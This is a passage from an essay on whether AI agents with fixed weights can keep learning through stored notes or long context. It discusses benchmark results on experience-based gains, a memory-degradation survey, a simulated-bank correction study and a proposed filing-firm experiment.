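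*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests directly for improvement. A system works through a series of related problems in each of six fields, including software, disease forecasting and strategy games. In one series, it answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database that has obscure column names and records prices in cents for some products and dollars for others. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

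A strong model might score well without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues compare each system with itself. They run it once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every problem:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history of earlier problems in its context window, gained 25.4%. The same model with a notepad that it updated itself gained 18.2%, and its results were barely better than those of GPT-5.4 starting each problem afresh. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost more to run than any other system.

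Nobody knows the best way to learn many of these tasks, so the maximum score may be out of reach, and a gain of 25% doesn't mean the model learned a quarter as well as a person would. The failures are more informative. Systems often held on to an early mistake even when feedback contradicted it, and those with the full history gave too much weight to the most recent problems. In the filing case, an agent like this might misread the rule on Monday and still misapply it on Friday after several corrections.

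These results favour Greenblatt's guess about in-context learning over the idea that tidy notes are enough. They don't count against external storage itself, because a scaffold could save the full history to a file and reload it later. But that history soon outgrows the context window of a GPT-4-class model, which then has to rely on selected notes much sooner than the newer systems do. Those systems lost much of the benefit when they selected and summarised.

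Notes can also become harmful. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, describes an experiment in which a language model kept merging and rewriting its stored lessons. The notes helped at first, then became less useful, and eventually made the agent perform worse than it would have with no memory. The damage depended on how much the model had written rather than on any single bad entry. The survey also describes a benchmark showing that ordinary tests can miss this kind of damage unless testers control how often later tasks reuse earlier knowledge.

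### Corrections at a simulated bank

Tablan and colleagues report a more encouraging result. Their agent handles 97 requests from simulated bank customers. It can search about 700 policy documents but has to work out which rules apply. It goes through the full set of requests four times, and after each attempt the model writes a rule in the form "when this happens, do that". The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

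An agent using Mistral Large, an open model from late 2025, succeeded 1.6 times as often with memory as without it when the only feedback was whether an attempt had succeeded. It succeeded 2.6 times as often when it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. With Claude Sonnet 5, these corrections raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. Tablan and colleagues were testing a memory system they had built, but a program scored the attempts, and they have released the data.

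This is good evidence that an agent with fixed weights can retain what people tell it. It is weaker evidence of broader learning, because the same 97 requests came back in every round and each correction contained the solution to that request. Even with these corrections, Mistral Large failed to solve 62 of the 84 requests it never solved without memory. Missing knowledge can't fully explain these failures, because in earlier tests the best models solved only about 40% of the requests when testers put the essential documents in the prompt.

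When Tablan and colleagues also gave each model the other's notes, Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22.4 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 6.6. So the notes contained knowledge that another model could use. A GPT-4-class model might benefit in the same way from a stronger model's notes, but the stronger model would then have done part of the learning. GPT-6 Astra, which invented its own shorthand for the ARC-AGI-3 games, shows how much a capable model can gain from notes it starts from scratch.

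### Findings that would decide the matter

Whether written notes can stand in for learning depends on whether skill on *new* tasks keeps rising with experience while the weights stay fixed. Voyager comes closest to testing this with GPT-4, but it ran for only 160 rounds in a game the model already knew a lot about.

A better test would give a GPT-4-class agent several months of filing for an invented firm. The kinds of documents would keep changing, and the firm would use rules that no model could have seen in training, some of which would change along the way. Testers would compare the agent with an identical one whose notes they erased every night, and with newly hired people who received the same corrections. They would also train a copy of the model on the same experience, to see what it can learn through changes to its weights that it can't learn through notes.

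If the agent with notes kept improving about as fast as the new staff, the objection that retrieval hides a missing memory would be much weaker. If it improved for a week and then levelled off while the trained copy kept improving, Hendrycks and colleagues would be right that notes leave something out. If both versions levelled off early and the new staff didn't, the problem would probably be what the model can learn from a correction, wherever the system stores it.

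The testers should then move the agent to a second firm with different rules. A clerk who has worked in one office usually settles into the next one faster, having learned which questions to ask and which mistakes are common. If the agent needs just as many corrections at the second firm as at the first, it has recorded how one office does its filing but has not become better at learning a job.
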